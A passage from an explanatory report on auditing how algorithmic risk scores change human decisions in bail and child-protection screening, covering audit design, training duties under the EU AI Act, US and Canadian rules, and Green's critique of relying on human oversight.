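High hardship lowers the detention rate by 30 points when judges can't see the score, but by only 10 when they can. The audit's main result is the 20-point difference between these effects. If each of the four groups contains n independent decisions, the standard error of that difference is at most 1/√n. With 100 decisions in each group, it could be as much as 10 points, so a 20-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 400, it is at most 5 points, and the difference would be clear. If a few judges each decide many files, the audit would need more decisions, because one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other.

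To test a training course, the agency could train a randomly chosen half of its judges and then run the audit on everyone. If the trained judges showed a gap of nearly 30 points with the score visible, and the others still showed a gap of 10, the course would have restored the weight that the trained judges give to hardship.

Auditors have to choose the files carefully. If judges conclude from a score that a defendant is extremely dangerous, they may detain that person whatever the hardship. They would then seem to be giving hardship less weight, when only their estimate of the risk had changed. To avoid this, auditors could use files whose scores roughly match the risk that other judges estimate without seeing the scores.

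Judges may also be more careful with fictional files than with real ones. To test real cases, auditors could follow the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, which chose at random which families' scores the teams could see. They would also have to record what each caller alleged, to check whether serious allegations affected decisions as much when teams saw the score. Some managers will object that hiding a useful score could leave a child in danger. That objection is weakest when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it helps, so the best time to run such a trial is while the tool is being introduced.

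Decisions made without the score are an imperfect benchmark, because judges may have been ignoring hardship before the tool arrived. In that case the audit would show no change, and reviewers would miss the fault. Reviewers should also compare a sample of both kinds of decision with the legal test.

### Legal duties to train

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that use AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. As part of the Digital Omnibus amendments, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy. Agencies therefore need to check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

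The Act has more specific rules for high-risk systems, which include many tools for deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard the system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits, and the later one to AI inside regulated products.

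In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to ensure that people who operate high-impact AI are trained well enough to interpret and act on its output. The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, which run the child-protection hotlines.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels of impact and sets training requirements by level. At the second level, an agency must document how the system works. At the third, staff must also complete training, and at the fourth, the training must recur. Green notes that the directive also requires human intervention and a final decision by a person for high-risk systems.

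An agency could meet the training requirements in all these rules without checking whether its staff still give each legal criterion its proper weight. Article 14, for example, mentions automation bias but not a change in criteria. Staff could also have the general AI literacy that the OECD expects most public employees to need and still not know that a particular score leaves out the caller's allegation.

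### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some emphasise the official's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Second, the policies give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool, point to the person in charge of checking it and blame that person when something goes wrong.

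Training could make it easier for an agency to blame its staff for problems with the tool or the office. Once all its screeners have passed a course, the agency has a record that each of them knew the tool's limits. If a screener then follows a misleading score, managers can call it an individual failure, even if the tool predicts the wrong thing and the office discourages overrides.

Other researchers have found officials more capable than Green's account suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while all four of the others used specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Snow (2021), in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, interviewed front-line officials and found that they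 most often combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgement and rarely deferred to it.

These findings weaken Green's first point without refuting it. The physicians in Pakistan were also specialists working on diagnoses, and planted errors still misled them after 20 hours of training. Snow's evidence comes from interviews, and people may not notice when they defer.

The Colorado trial is a stronger reply because it measured real decisions and children's later injuries. Grimon and Mills attribute the good results partly to workers' clear understanding of what went into the score and partly to an advantage the workers had over it. But their evidence concerns one tool in one county, so agencies without the same conditions can't assume the same result.

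Green proposes a two-stage process of institutional oversight for government algorithms, rather than banning them or letting them run unsupervised. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Second, the public would have to review that justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it, before the agency could use the algorithm. A promise of human oversight would not justify using an algorithm that was badly suited to the decision.

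Requiring a county to explain in public how predicted removal relates to the test for neglect would address part of the problem that training can't solve. The county would have to say whether it was adding a new criterion, and a body with the authority to set the test could then adopt or reject it.

Approval comes before officials start using the tool, however, and its scores may change how they weigh cases only after months of use. A county could make the approval temporary and require an audit, with the scores hidden from officials, before renewing it.
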